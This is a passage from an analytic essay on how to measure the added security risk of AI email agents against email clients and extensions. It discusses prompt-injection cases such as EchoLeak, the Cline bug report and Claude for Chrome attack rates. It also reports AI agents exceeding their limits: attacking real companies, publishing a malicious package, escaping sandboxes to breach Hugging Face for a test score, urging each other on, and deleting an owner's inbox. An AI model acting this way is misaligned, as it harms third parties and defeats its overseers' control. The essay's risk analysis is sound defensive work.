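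This only partly applies to agents. The compiler's code determines which token it uses for which purpose. A model with one token for replying to the dentist and another for forwarding mail to any address may use the wrong one if a message contains instructions to do so. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". Tokens can still help apply his rule about strangers' text, because the software can withhold the dangerous tokens while the model reads that text.

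An attack in January 2026 followed Hardy's pattern. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the makers of the coding assistant Cline used a Claude-based program to sort problem reports, which anyone with a GitHub account could file. An attacker filed a report whose title looked like a note about performance but contained an instruction to install a package. By exploiting several more weaknesses, the attacker got malicious code into an official update, which installed the OpenClaw agent on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. The attack began with a prompt injection in the title of a bug report, which few people would have listed as an entry point.

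There is less evidence about email. In February 2026 *Agentic Email* reported no known major breach through an email agent. By October the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails written to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. These emails are evidence of attempted attacks, but they don't show whether any succeeded.

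### The lethal trifecta

Willison's rule of thumb is that an agent is dangerous when it combines three features: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can follow a planted instruction to look up a secret and send it to the attacker. An email agent has all three as soon as it connects to a mailbox.

An email client also has all three features of the trifecta, since it stores private mail, receives messages from strangers and can send messages. If we used the trifecta as a checklist of permissions, we would have to reject every email program. It works as a warning about agents because they are open to prompt injection, whereas the owner of an email client decides what passes between the three features.

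The trifecta reveals another weakness in the attack surface score, which adds up openings as if each caused harm on its own. If the agent loses its ability to send, its methods in the table fall from 6 to 5, or about 17%. But if sending was the only way to get data out, the risk of a planted instruction stealing her mail falls to almost nothing.

*Agentic Email* describes a man whose email agent could read his mail but not change it, had no internet connection, and wrote suggested replies to a plain text file for him to review. It was much less useful than an agent that answers by itself. Removing every way for data to leave is also harder than it sounds, because an agent can leak data by loading an image from a web address that contains the data.

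The trifecta covers only data theft. It doesn't cover an agent that can delete messages but can't send anything, even though an attacker could still get that agent to empty the mailbox.

### Counting every text as an entry point

A defender of the metric can reply that the fault lies in careless counting, not in the measure. If any text the agent reads can act as a command, the analyst should count every such text as an entry point. Howard and colleagues already have terms for this. They call something that brings in hidden code a "carrier" and the function that runs the code an "eval function". Their examples are email messages and mail programs, respectively. On their account, turning off macros in a word processor removes an eval function. In these terms, the model would be a new and very broad eval function.

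This is a good reply, and it improves the score. If a stranger can get the agent to send and delete as easily as he can email it, the effort for each drops from 4 to 1 and the agent's total is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, twice the client's 6. If the attack takes some skill and the effort is 2, the agent's total is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8.

So the agent's methods are either a third worse than the client's or twice as bad, depending on the value given to effort, which a list of permissions doesn't show. Effort now means how hard it is to write text that this particular model will follow, and only testing can establish that. The original measure was attractive because it didn't require such estimates.

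It is also unclear what should count as one entry point. If each message counts separately, the score mostly reflects how much mail the owner gets. If each kind of text counts once (message, attachment, calendar invitation, web page), an agent that reads five emails from strangers a year scores the same as one that reads five thousand.

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) addresses some of these problems. It assesses OpenClaw as used by a hypothetical developer who runs a booking website and lets the agent answer customer email. In one scenario, a malicious customer hides instructions in an attachment to get other customers' records. The attacker must both steer the model and get the data out. *MATRA* rates each step by its easiest route, then rates the whole attack by the step less likely to succeed. This handles combinations better than a sum does, because blocking every route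 for getting the data out lowers the rating even if the model remains easy to steer.

The scenario gets the highest risk rating, 9. It stays at 9 if the developer runs the agent's system commands in a sealed environment without network access, because the agent can still email the records or put them in an image address that his chat app loads automatically. The rating falls to 3 if he limits whom the agent may write to and strips suspicious web addresses from its output. Limiting recipients may be awkward in practice, because the attacker is a customer and the agent's job is to answer customers. For much the same reason, the likelihood that the attacker can steer the model stays high with or without these measures.

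Extended like this, the method can help someone decide how to build an agent, but it is less useful for showing that an agent is no riskier than an email client. The likelihoods are expert judgements on a three-step scale, which Van hamme and colleagues suggest improving with data from tests and real use. A comparison would also need a similar analysis of the owner working by hand. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends continuous measurement, including how often an agent takes unsafe actions in tests. This rate measures behaviour, and it can differ between two agents with the same entry points.

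### Harm without an attacker

No method of counting entry points covers a judgement failure, because no attacker is involved. Howard and colleagues define an attack as a series of actions that ends with an adversary getting what he wants. If the developer in *MATRA* asks his agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent ignores the condition "unpaid" and cancels the paid ones too, an attack surface measure would not count the error because there is no adversary.

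Van hamme and colleagues rate this accident 6 out of 9, but to do so they have to replace the attacker's skill with an estimate of how likely the model is to get the command wrong. The damage half of the metric is still useful. An agent that can only read the database can't cancel anything, so limiting it to read access lowers the rating to 3.

Attack surface doesn't measure how often an agent makes mistakes when no one is attacking it. Two email agents could have the same permissions and the same resistance to planted instructions, while one deletes the wrong message once in every 10,000 deletions and the other once in every 100. Their attack surface scores would be identical, but over the same number of deletions the second would lose a hundred times as many of its owner's messages.

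## Discretion: the choices an agent makes itself

A system has discretion in a situation if at least two permitted actions fit its instructions and its own processing picks one of them. For example, when the dentist's office asks to move the appointment, an email agent told to deal with the routine mail can follow that instruction by accepting, declining, proposing another time or leaving the message for the owner. Because email agents can choose differently, two with identical attack surfaces can have very different error rates.

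"Instructions" here means everything a person wrote to govern the program, including its code. A model's parameters are not instructions in this sense. They determine its output, or at least the odds of each output, but nobody wrote the reply to the dentist into them, and nobody could have looked it up there beforehand. The programmers of an email client, by contrast, wrote down what happens when the owner clicks "delete".

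The number of actions an agent can choose from matters less than how much their results differ. An agent that can choose only between "Dear" and "Hello" as a greeting has discretion, but its choice doesn't affect the outcome.

Ronald Dworkin, in *The Model of Rules* (1967), compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, because it exists only as a space left open by surrounding restrictions. If a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant has weak discretion. He must use judgement to apply the standard in the order, and he can get it wrong. If the lieutenant tells him to take any five men, the sergeant has strong discretion, because the order contains no standard for choosing. He can still choose foolishly, but he can't disobey by picking the wrong five. Dworkin also called discretion weak in a second sense, when nobody has the authority to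 overrule the decision.

The owner who tells her agent to clear out what she doesn't need gives it weak discretion. She has an unwritten standard in mind, and she will be angry if the agent deletes her tax return. The agent may instead act as if it had strong discretion and could do anything she hasn't forbidden. If it deletes the tax return permanently, the decision is also final, which is Dworkin's other sense of discretion.

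An agent can still have discretion when a person must approve its choices. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish the right to decide (formal authority) from effective control over the decision (real authority). In their model, a boss learns enough to choose for herself with probability E, and a subordinate does so with probability e. When only the subordinate knows the options, the boss does best to accept his proposal, provided their interests are close enough. His choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E) × e. If the agent always has a draft ready, and the mailbox owner reads one draft in five properly and approves the rest unread, then e is 1 and E is 0.2. The agent then has real authority over 80% of the replies, even though the owner has formal authority over all of them.

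Aghion and Tirole also found a drawback to close supervision, since a subordinate whose boss keeps overruling him has less reason to gather information. This drawback probably doesn't apply to an email agent, which won't put in less effort because it was overruled.

### What discretion is not

People often confuse discretion with a program's permissions, autonomy (how long it runs unsupervised), randomness or capability. In the mailbox example, a program could have a lot of any one of these properties and very little of the others.

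| Property | A program that has mainly this |
|---|---|
| Permission | A backup tool that may read, change and delete everything, and copies the mailbox when the owner presses a button |
| Autonomy | A rule that has moved the bank's messages into one folder for six years while nobody looked |
| Randomness | A tool that adds a quotation, drawn by lot, to one message when she clicks |
| Capability | A search tool that finds a phrase among 200,000 messages in a second |
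| Discretion | A small and rather poor model that labels one message "urgent" or "later" at her click, with the instruction to mark what matters |

The quotation tool has no discretion because its instructions are to pick at random. The labelling model has discretion, even if it always gives the same message the same label, because nobody told it what matters. It is still nearly harmless. Discretion becomes dangerous when combined with broad permissions and long unsupervised runs. Greater capability can raise or lower the risk, since a more capable model misreads fewer messages but can also find more actions to take.

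### Harm from a model nobody has compromised

In its request for information, NIST set aside the risks that agents share with other software, such as faulty login checks, and asked about three kinds that come from the model:

1. An outsider attacks the model, either by corrupting its training data or by planting text for it to read, as in prompt injection.
2. Somebody deliberately builds a backdoor into the model, so that it misbehaves on a certain cue.
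3. A model that nobody has compromised still behaves in a way that threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. In a mailbox, that means it leaks the mail, alters it or makes it unusable.

Attacks on AI agents and backdoors in them have rough equivalents in older software. Criminals exploit flaws in email clients, and a dishonest programmer could hide a backdoor in one. But an email client that works as its programmers intended and that no one has tampered with doesn't choose to empty the mailbox.

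NIST gives specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of its goal but defeats the purpose, as an example of harm from an uncompromised model. For instance, an agent whose owner asks for an inbox with no unread messages could mark everything as read. NIST's wording is broad enough to cover simple misunderstandings too.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, replied to NIST in March 2026. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, list four differences between agents and traditional software:

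| | Traditional software | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Explicit logic defines the behaviour, and the same input gives the same output | Billions of parameters define it, and the same input can give different outputs |
| Traceability | Engineers can trace behaviour to particular lines of code | Nobody can directly inspect the chain of cause and effect |
| Detection | Failures usually leave distinct traces | A failure may look much like a legitimate output |
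| Patching | Engineers can repair the faulty lines and confirm the repair by testing | Retraining may help, but it is hard to confirm that the weakness has gone |

The first difference the mailbox's owner would notice is in how mistakes are detected. The reply accepting ten o'clock on Friday is polite, correctly spelled and addressed to the right person. It looks like every good reply the agent has sent, so she may not learn of the problem until she misses her train.

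Hayum and colleagues overstate how thoroughly traditional software can be tested when they write that developers can test its decision boundaries exhaustively. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and nobody tests them all. They also group two different things under specification, whether an agent makes the same choice each time and whether its owner knows that choice in advance. Developers can remove most of the randomness from a model by having it always output the most likely next word. The agent would then accept ten o'clock every time it received that message, but the owner still wouldn't have known in advance that it would.

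More importantly, they reply that organisations have to extend trust "beyond a system's execution to its judgment". The owner trusts her email client's execution if she believes that clicking "delete" removes only the selected message. To trust the agent's judgement, she has to believe that it will delete only messages she would have deleted. A security audit can support the first belief but provides very little evidence about the second.

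They add that two agents built on the same model can carry very different risks, depending among other things on what they are allowed to do, whether their actions can be undone and when a person has to approve them.

### Three parts of the marginal risk

These distinctions make it possible to split marginal risk by cause:

ΔR = ΔF + ΔH + ΔJ

F is the expected loss from ordinary software flaws, H the loss from choices that an outsider has hijacked, and J the loss from judgement failures. Each Δ is the difference from the baseline. The $3 of marginal risk in the earlier example might break down like this, again with invented figures:

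| Cause of loss | Agent | Owner using the client | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software flaws | $1 | $0 | +$1 |
| Choices an outsider hijacked | $9 | $14 | −$5 |
| Own bad choices | $15 | $8 | +$7 |
| **Total** | **$25** | **$22** | **+$3** |

The owner's hijacked choices are those a phishing email tricks her into making. This agent resists outsiders better than she does but loses more through its own mistakes. Someone who knows only the $3 figure might pay for a better filter for planted instructions, even though the agent's own choices cost more.

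Comparing the agent and the client without their owner would give the client a zero for losses from both hijacked choices and its own choices, because it doesn't make any. When the owner uses the client, she makes those choices and the losses come from her, so leaving her out makes the agent look worse than it is.

The loss from the agent's own choices depends on how many it makes without review, what share of them are destructive, and how much each one costs. Suppose the email agent makes 50 unreviewed choices a day and 1 in 100,000 is destructive, such as deleting the only copy of a contract. The expected number of destructive events per user each year is

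50 × 365 × 1/100,000 ≈ 0.18

or about one every five and a half years. If the events are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 17%. An email client scores zero on this count however long it runs. The owner doesn't, and if she would make the same 50 choices by hand and get more than 1 in 100,000 disastrously wrong, the agent reduces this part of the risk.

The owner could lower the 0.18 in three ways. She could make actions reversible, for instance by having the agent move messages to a trash folder that keeps them for 30 days. She could require approval for the riskiest actions. Or she could narrow the instructions, telling the agent to file newsletters, draft replies about appointments, and leave everything else alone.

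| Change | Assumption | Destructive events a year | About one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 unreviewed choices a day | 0.18 | 5.5 years |
| Reversible actions | She notices and undoes 80% | 0.037 | 27 years |
| Approval step | She stops 70% | 0.055 | 18 years |
| Narrower instructions | 10 choices a day, same error rate | 0.037 | 27 years |
| All three | The effects are independent | 0.002 | 460 years |

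The last row is optimistic because an owner who knows about the trash folder may approve deletions more carelessly, and if she overlooks a mistake when approving, she would probably also miss it during the next 30 days. Reversibility also depends on the action. Hayum and colleagues count draft emails as easy to roll back and money transfers as irreversible, and a sent email is much closer to a money transfer. Narrower instructions help partly by making the agent do less, so some of the improvement comes from moving work to the owner, who makes mistakes of her own.

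### Claude models that broke into real systems

The 1 in 100,000 figure is invented, and we can't calculate the real one from the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026. Those incidents show that agents can make harmful choices even when no attacker is involved.

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026 and added a fourth incident and a much longer analysis in September. All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The models therefore had permission to attack something, but their prompts didn't specify which systems were in bounds. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the exercises.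 They also ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target with the same name as a real company. In four runs, the model found the real company online, recognised it as real, and attacked it, assuming it was part of the exercise. It took credentials, got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 chose a longer route. It had read that the fictional company's staff would install a software package that didn't yet exist on PyPI, Python's public package library, so it decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It needed an email address to open an account, and it spent hundreds of steps looking for a phone number and money to pay for one before it found a free email service that worked. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security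 company, whose credentials the model then used to get into a live database.

An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the machine was not part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, and said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything was simulated. By September it had revised that view. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. The researchers also reran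 the model from the point just before it committed to the malicious package. Stronger evidence of a real network raised the share of runs that acknowledged the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those reruns it still searched for a simulated way to do so.

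So correcting the model's information was not enough to correct its choice. Anthropic suspects momentum, and its test of this is relevant to the narrower instructions in the mailbox example. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in bounds. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, the model stopped at once in 90% of reruns. That fell to 55% with one step in between and 40% with three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. These reruns began when the model was already close to doing harm, so an instruction given at the start might work better, but an owner shouldn't count on a single sentence to control an agent for a whole day. Momentum also means that bad choices come in clusters, so the average of 0.18 a year could come from a single afternoon in which the agent deletes a dozen files.

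Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions. This makes it harder to blame the open connection for the model's behaviour.

A better reason for caution about applying this to email is that these models were told to attack a computer, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic also found that its current safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, newer models took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5.

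### The Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, the agent in the Australian case was doing ordinary research on medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It was an internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards of public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics institute, then turned to a government website that produces reports on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

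Anyone with a browser could request reports from that site, so the agent had the same permissions as any member of the public, but it chose to go further. OpenAI's email to the government, which Information Age quotes, described a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. The agent used it to read parts of internal program files and settings, list files, and create and read back a small test file.

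The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials or deleted anything, and Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, also reported that it had not accessed individuals' medical records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent had read public and non-public files and that a forensic investigation was under way (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He also complained that OpenAI had taken far too long to tell the government, which received the company's email almost twelve weeks after the event.

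Some security researchers doubted that this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found that the site's archived code sent visitors to a guest entrance that required no password, and suggested that the files the agent wrote might have been the chart images the site makes for everyone. This account would explain how the agent got in, but it doesn't fit well with OpenAI's description of a test file and of a server that could be made to follow instructions. Three days after Martin's article, OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

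The dispute matters less for the comparison argument than it might seem. Even if the site's settings were careless, a person with a browser could have entered it the same way for years and seen only charts. Martin also reports that an analysis by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found that related agents had used real attack techniques, including SQL injection, on other sites during routine data searches, without being asked to attack anything.

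### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran in isolated environments with reduced safeguards. They could fetch software packages from an internal server, but OpenAI had not given them internet access or, in many of these environments, any way to communicate with each other.

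The agents used the package server as a message board and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. Some agents that were stuck on their tasks then looked for answers on other companies' systems. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

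The agents did all this for a test score. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the agents already had the hidden answer, but they had read online that the grader also checked how a model had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the intrusion gained them nothing. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

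This case goes beyond discretion as defined above, because the agents did things that their permissions were supposed to rule out. It is a problem for both the equal-access premise and the premise that access determines risk. A list of permissions describes the access an agent starts with, but a capable agent may gain more by finding flaws in other programs, which an email client doesn't do even if it has a flaw itself.

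The boundary between hijacked choices and an agent's own choices is also less clear here. One agent noted in its reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of agents adopting goals from each other. The case resembles prompt injection because the text came from outside the user's instructions, but no hostile person was behind it. An analyst could count such harm under either heading, but not both.

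### When discretion prevents harm

The discussion so far covers only the harm that discretion causes, but discretion can also prevent harm. A program without discretion carries out a mistaken instruction just as it would a sensible one. In October 2025, for example, automation at Amazon's cloud business erased the network addresses of one of its own services. Similarly, if the mailbox owner sets up a rule that deletes everything from addresses beginning with "noreply", and her bank sends fraud warnings from such an address, the rule deletes the warnings. An agent with the same instruction might keep them and ask whether she meant to delete them.

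The loss from the agent's own choices should therefore be net of the losses it prevents. If the rule would destroy something important 0.4 times a year and the agent would catch three quarters of those cases, the agent prevents 0.3 losses a year and causes 0.18, which leaves 0.12 fewer overall. This is a good argument for the agent if the owner would otherwise rely on rules. It is weaker if the baseline is an email client with no rules, because the owner then sees the bank's warning herself and there is no automatic deletion to prevent.

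It also depends on how often agents notice mistakes in practice. The Anthropic incidents offer some evidence on both sides. Opus 4.7 attacked the real company much less often in reruns that included clues that nobody had authorised the attack, whereas an ordinary attack script would not respond to such clues. But the research model that had stopped by itself carried on with the attack in most reruns, so its restraint may have been luck.

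The owner can keep much of the benefit of discretion by letting her agent do less than she asked, but not more. It could keep a message she told it to delete, but not delete one she hasn't mentioned. Holding back can also cause problems, since an agent that hesitates over an invoice may make her pay late, but she can usually fix those more easily than a lost contract. For this to work, the agent has to be able to stop and treat stopping as an acceptable result. OpenAI lists difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the causes of the Hugging Face intrusion, and found that its agents rarely gave up even when a task looked impossible.

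## Email clients and browser extensions as the baseline

The email client and the browser extension seem to be the two ordinary programs most like an email agent. Either can hold the permissions the agent needs. People have used both for twenty years or more, and both have had some bad security failures, which show which of an agent's risks older software already had.

### Machines already read the mail

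The company behind the email assistant alfred_ argues in *Is It Safe to Let AI Read Your Email* that the assistant adds one more reader to email that is already being read. Gmail and Outlook scan messages to catch spam and run their smart features, and employers can often read staff mail. The company's baseline is therefore that "multiple machines and potentially multiple people already read my email". The assistant needs broad access, but so does any email client.

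A defender could go further and argue that imperfect models already make unsupervised decisions about almost everyone's email. Many spam filters are statistical models that read text from strangers, some of it written to fool them, and act on it without asking the user. If a filter wrongly puts a job offer in the junk folder, the user may never see it. People have long accepted these mistakes, and few would want to give up spam filtering.

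This is a good answer to someone who thinks no machine should ever see her tax return. For choosing between vendors, alfred_ suggests asking whether the company trains models on her mail, how it encrypts the mail, where and for how long it stores it, and which employees can see it. These questions are sensible, but they only cover what the company does with her data. A company could answer them all well and still sell an assistant that forwards her password-reset emails to a stranger. The page's ranking of the "real risks" of such assistants puts vendor lock-in and over-reliance first and omits prompt injection.

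Spam filters are a poor baseline for an AI agent that reads email because the agent can do more after reading a message. A filter can only deliver the message or put it in the junk folder, so a criminal who fools it gets one email delivered. An agent that reads the same text can request any action its tools allow.

Even the claim that an agent has the same access as an email client or browser extension needs checking. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* looks at ChatGPT's agent, which reaches email, calendars, cloud storage and code repositories through "connectors". With its memory feature turned on, the agent can combine data the user shared earlier with the current request and store some of the result. OpenAI acknowledged that letting the agent work directly with people's data "introduces new risks".

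OpenClaw, the agent that decides for itself when to use its add-ons, is also vulnerable to ordinary configuration errors. Krebs on Security reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of installations whose control page was open to the internet. Through a badly configured page, an outsider could read every credential the agent used and months of private messages from every connected service, and could change messages before the owner saw them. No model has to make a mistake for this to happen, so an email client is a fair baseline. But a badly configured email client usually exposes one or two mailboxes, while a badly configured OpenClaw installation exposes everything the owner has connected.

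### Two attacks that needed no click

Email clients can act on a message before the user opens it. In March 2023 Microsoft patched an Outlook flaw, CVE-2023-23397, that let an attacker steal a victim's login this way. The attacker sent a message or calendar item with a reminder, and set the hidden field for the reminder's sound to an address on his own server. When Outlook tried to fetch the sound, Windows treated the server as an ordinary file server and tried to log in, which sent the attacker a value computed from the victim's password. He could then use that value to enter other systems as the victim, or try to work out the password from it. Microsoft found that a Russia-based group had already used the flaw against government, transport, energy and military organisations in Europe.

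EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, also began with an email. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and documents. The attacker words his instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient, so Microsoft's filter for planted instructions doesn't catch them. The employee doesn't have to open the email. When she later asks Copilot about something else, it searches her mail and files and picks up the attacker's email along with internal documents. The model then follows his instructions and puts the most sensitive information from its input into the web address of an image in its answer. Her browser automatically loads the image through a Microsoft service that the page allows, which sends the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers and said it knew of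 no affected customers.

Anyone who knew the victim's address could start either attack, and neither needed a click. In both cases, the data left when a program automatically fetched something from outside. Attacks without a click existed before AI. As far as is known, the Outlook flaw did more harm, since real attackers used it.

The Outlook flaw and EchoLeak differ in how Microsoft could repair them. Outlook had no good reason to fetch a reminder sound from a stranger's server, so Microsoft changed the code to stop it. Researchers soon found a way around the patch, and Microsoft patched it again. With EchoLeak, Microsoft could close the routes by which the data left, because those were ordinary software too. It couldn't close off the step in which the model followed the email's instructions, and a differently worded email might get past the filter again.

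The two flaws also differ in what the attacker had to know. The Outlook flaw always yielded a login. The EchoLeak attacker didn't need to know what was in the company's files, because he could have Copilot pick out the most sensitive information, using the same discretion that makes it useful to employees.

### A deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying out OpenClaw when it began deleting the messages in her inbox. According to Krebs on Security, she had told it to "confirm before acting". She couldn't stop it by sending it messages from her phone, so she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

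Yue later said she had asked the agent to suggest what to delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test mailbox. She thought her real mailbox had produced more text than the model could take in at once, so the software replaced the earlier part with a summary and lost her instruction.

An email client can delete a whole inbox too. But if a client asks "Are you sure?" before it empties a folder, that check is part of its code and works however large the mailbox is. Yue's safeguard was a sentence in the model's input. If the scaffolding software had refused every deletion until she clicked a button, the model could have lost her instruction without deleting any mail. Two agents that both "ask first" can therefore give very different protection, depending on whether the check is in the software or only in the model's input.

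We can't tell from one incident how often this happens, and people who work on AI safety probably try out new agents sooner and more adventurously than most. It is still a clear judgement failure, because nobody attacked her and the agent stayed within its permissions. Weeks of good behaviour on a small test mailbox didn't predict what happened on the real one, so small tests designed to measure such failures could miss them.

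### Withholding the power to send

If Yue's agent had only been able to read her mail, it couldn't have deleted any. In *Agentic Email*, Martin Fowler says read-only access may reduce the risk, though his main concern is theft. Many services let people reset a forgotten password by email, so someone who can steer an agent inside a mailbox may also be able to take over the owner's other accounts.

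He gives the example of a person whose offline agent saves its drafts in a text file, which removes one part of the lethal trifecta. The file is plain text because a formatted draft could contain hidden instructions. A literal ban on internet access would also rule out any model that runs on its maker's servers, so most people would have to allow that one connection and block the rest.

Fowler thinks a smaller attack surface may require accepting the loss of capability. He concedes that he may be alarmist, but says attackers who aren't trying today may try tomorrow. This argument is reasonable for early 2026, but it gets weaker with each year that people use these agents widely without a breach.

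If the agent can't send or delete email, the email client becomes a much better baseline, because the owner again decides what leaves the mailbox. The two still differ somewhat, because a planted instruction could make the agent put a false bank account number into a draft reply to a customer, and the owner might send the draft without checking the number.

### Extensions and their updates

A browser extension is a small program that adds a function to a browser, such as blocking adverts or checking spelling. Its maker has to declare which permissions it needs, and the browser warns the user about the broad ones. Chrome's broadest permission lets an extension read and change all the user's data on every website. The extension can read her webmail and bank balance, and alter what she sees on either page. Many popular extensions have this permission for good reasons. A spelling checker, for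 instance, has to see what she types.

Google reviews extensions before publishing them in the Chrome Web Store. Its current rules require developers to submit all the code an extension runs, so reviewers can inspect it. Once a user has installed an extension, Chrome updates it automatically. If a new version needs permissions that trigger a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees, but a version that uses its existing permissions in a new way needs no consent.

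In December 2024, attackers tricked an employee of Cyberhaven, a data security company, into giving them access to its Chrome Web Store account, and then published a malicious version of its extension. The update passed Google's review, and Chrome began delivering it automatically to the extension's roughly 400,000 users. Cyberhaven removed it about a day later. Investigators linked the same campaign to more than thirty extensions, with about 2.6 million users in total.

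An agent's software can update in the same way, so people have already accepted this risk, or at least put up with it. But an agent's maker can also replace the model on its own servers, which leaves the permissions unchanged and gives a store no new package to review.

Agents can have add-ons, too. OpenClaw's are called skills, and users get them from a public store, ClawHub. A skill is mostly a text file of instructions for the model, sometimes with scripts attached. A malicious skill may therefore just tell the agent or its owner to download something, without containing any malicious code itself. According to Krebs on Security, O'Reilly's experiment on ClawHub demonstrated how easy such an attack was.

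### Counting bad add-ons

Both stores have had serious problems with malicious add-ons, but the published figures count different things. Google has reported on its own Chrome store, and the researchers Sheryl Hsu, Manda Tran and Aurore Fass studied that store's history from 2020 to 2023. The security companies Koi Security and Snyk each published a count for agent skills in February 2026.

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
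|---|---|---|
| Google | Chrome Web Store installs in 2024 that included malware | Less than 1% |
| Hsu, Tran and Fass | Users of extensions that contained malware, broke store policy or had known flaws | About 346 million, of which 280 million had malware |
| Koi Security | Malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub | 341, or 12% |
| Snyk | Malicious payloads that reviewers confirmed among 3,984 skills on ClawHub and another store | 76, or about 2% |

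Google counted installs and Koi Security counted listings, so the first and third rows don't show that agent add-ons are at least twelve times as dangerous as extensions. If a store has 88 honest add-ons with 10,000 installs each and 12 malicious ones with 10 installs each, 12% of its listings are malicious, but only about 0.014% of its installs are. Koi Security attributed 335 of its 341 malicious skills to a single campaign, so one group of criminals uploading many near-copies accounts for almost the whole percentage. That percentage is still useful to someone browsing the store, but it doesn't measure how many people were harmed.

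The Chrome figures are also consistent with each other, because a small share of a very large number of installs can still be hundreds of millions. The 346 million is the sum of each extension's users, so someone with three bad extensions is counted three times.

Koi Security's and Snyk's counts also differ by a factor of six, partly because Snyk's includes only what its reviewers confirmed and covers a second store. Both counts describe a store that was only a few months old. OpenClaw has since begun scanning uploads for malware, which should help with malicious scripts but probably less with malicious instructions written in ordinary language.

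These rates don't measure how much harm one bad add-on can do. An extension mostly stays inside the browser. OpenClaw is most useful with access to the owner's whole digital life, and James Wilson, a technology editor quoted by Krebs on Security, thinks far too many people install it on their own devices without isolating it. Even if the two stores had the same share of bad installs, the average harm from an OpenClaw skill would probably be greater than from an extension.

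### How often planted text works

Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is a convenient test of the extension baseline because it is an extension. It has an extension's permissions and gets updates through the same store as other extensions, but it also uses a model to read web pages and act on them.

In August 2025 Anthropic published results from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without special defences, planted instructions succeeded in 23.6% of cases. The rate fell to 11.2% after Anthropic added warnings in the model's instructions, filters for suspicious requests, approval for risky actions and a block on some kinds of website. In one attack that worked before these defences, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted them without asking.

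In November 2025 Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards, and 10.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the earlier ones. This test used an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work, so the 1.4% isn't directly comparable with the 11.2%. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, and these rates shouldn't be applied to them. Anthropic sells the product it tested, though it wrote that a rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk.

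An ordinary extension has no attack success rate comparable to a model's. Text on a web page can attack an extension if the programmer made a mistake, such as letting the extension run part of the page as code. The same text then works every time on that version and never after the flaw is fixed, so researchers count how many extensions have such flaws. With a model, the attacker can change the wording and try again, and some wordings succeed, so researchers measure how often attacks work on a single product.

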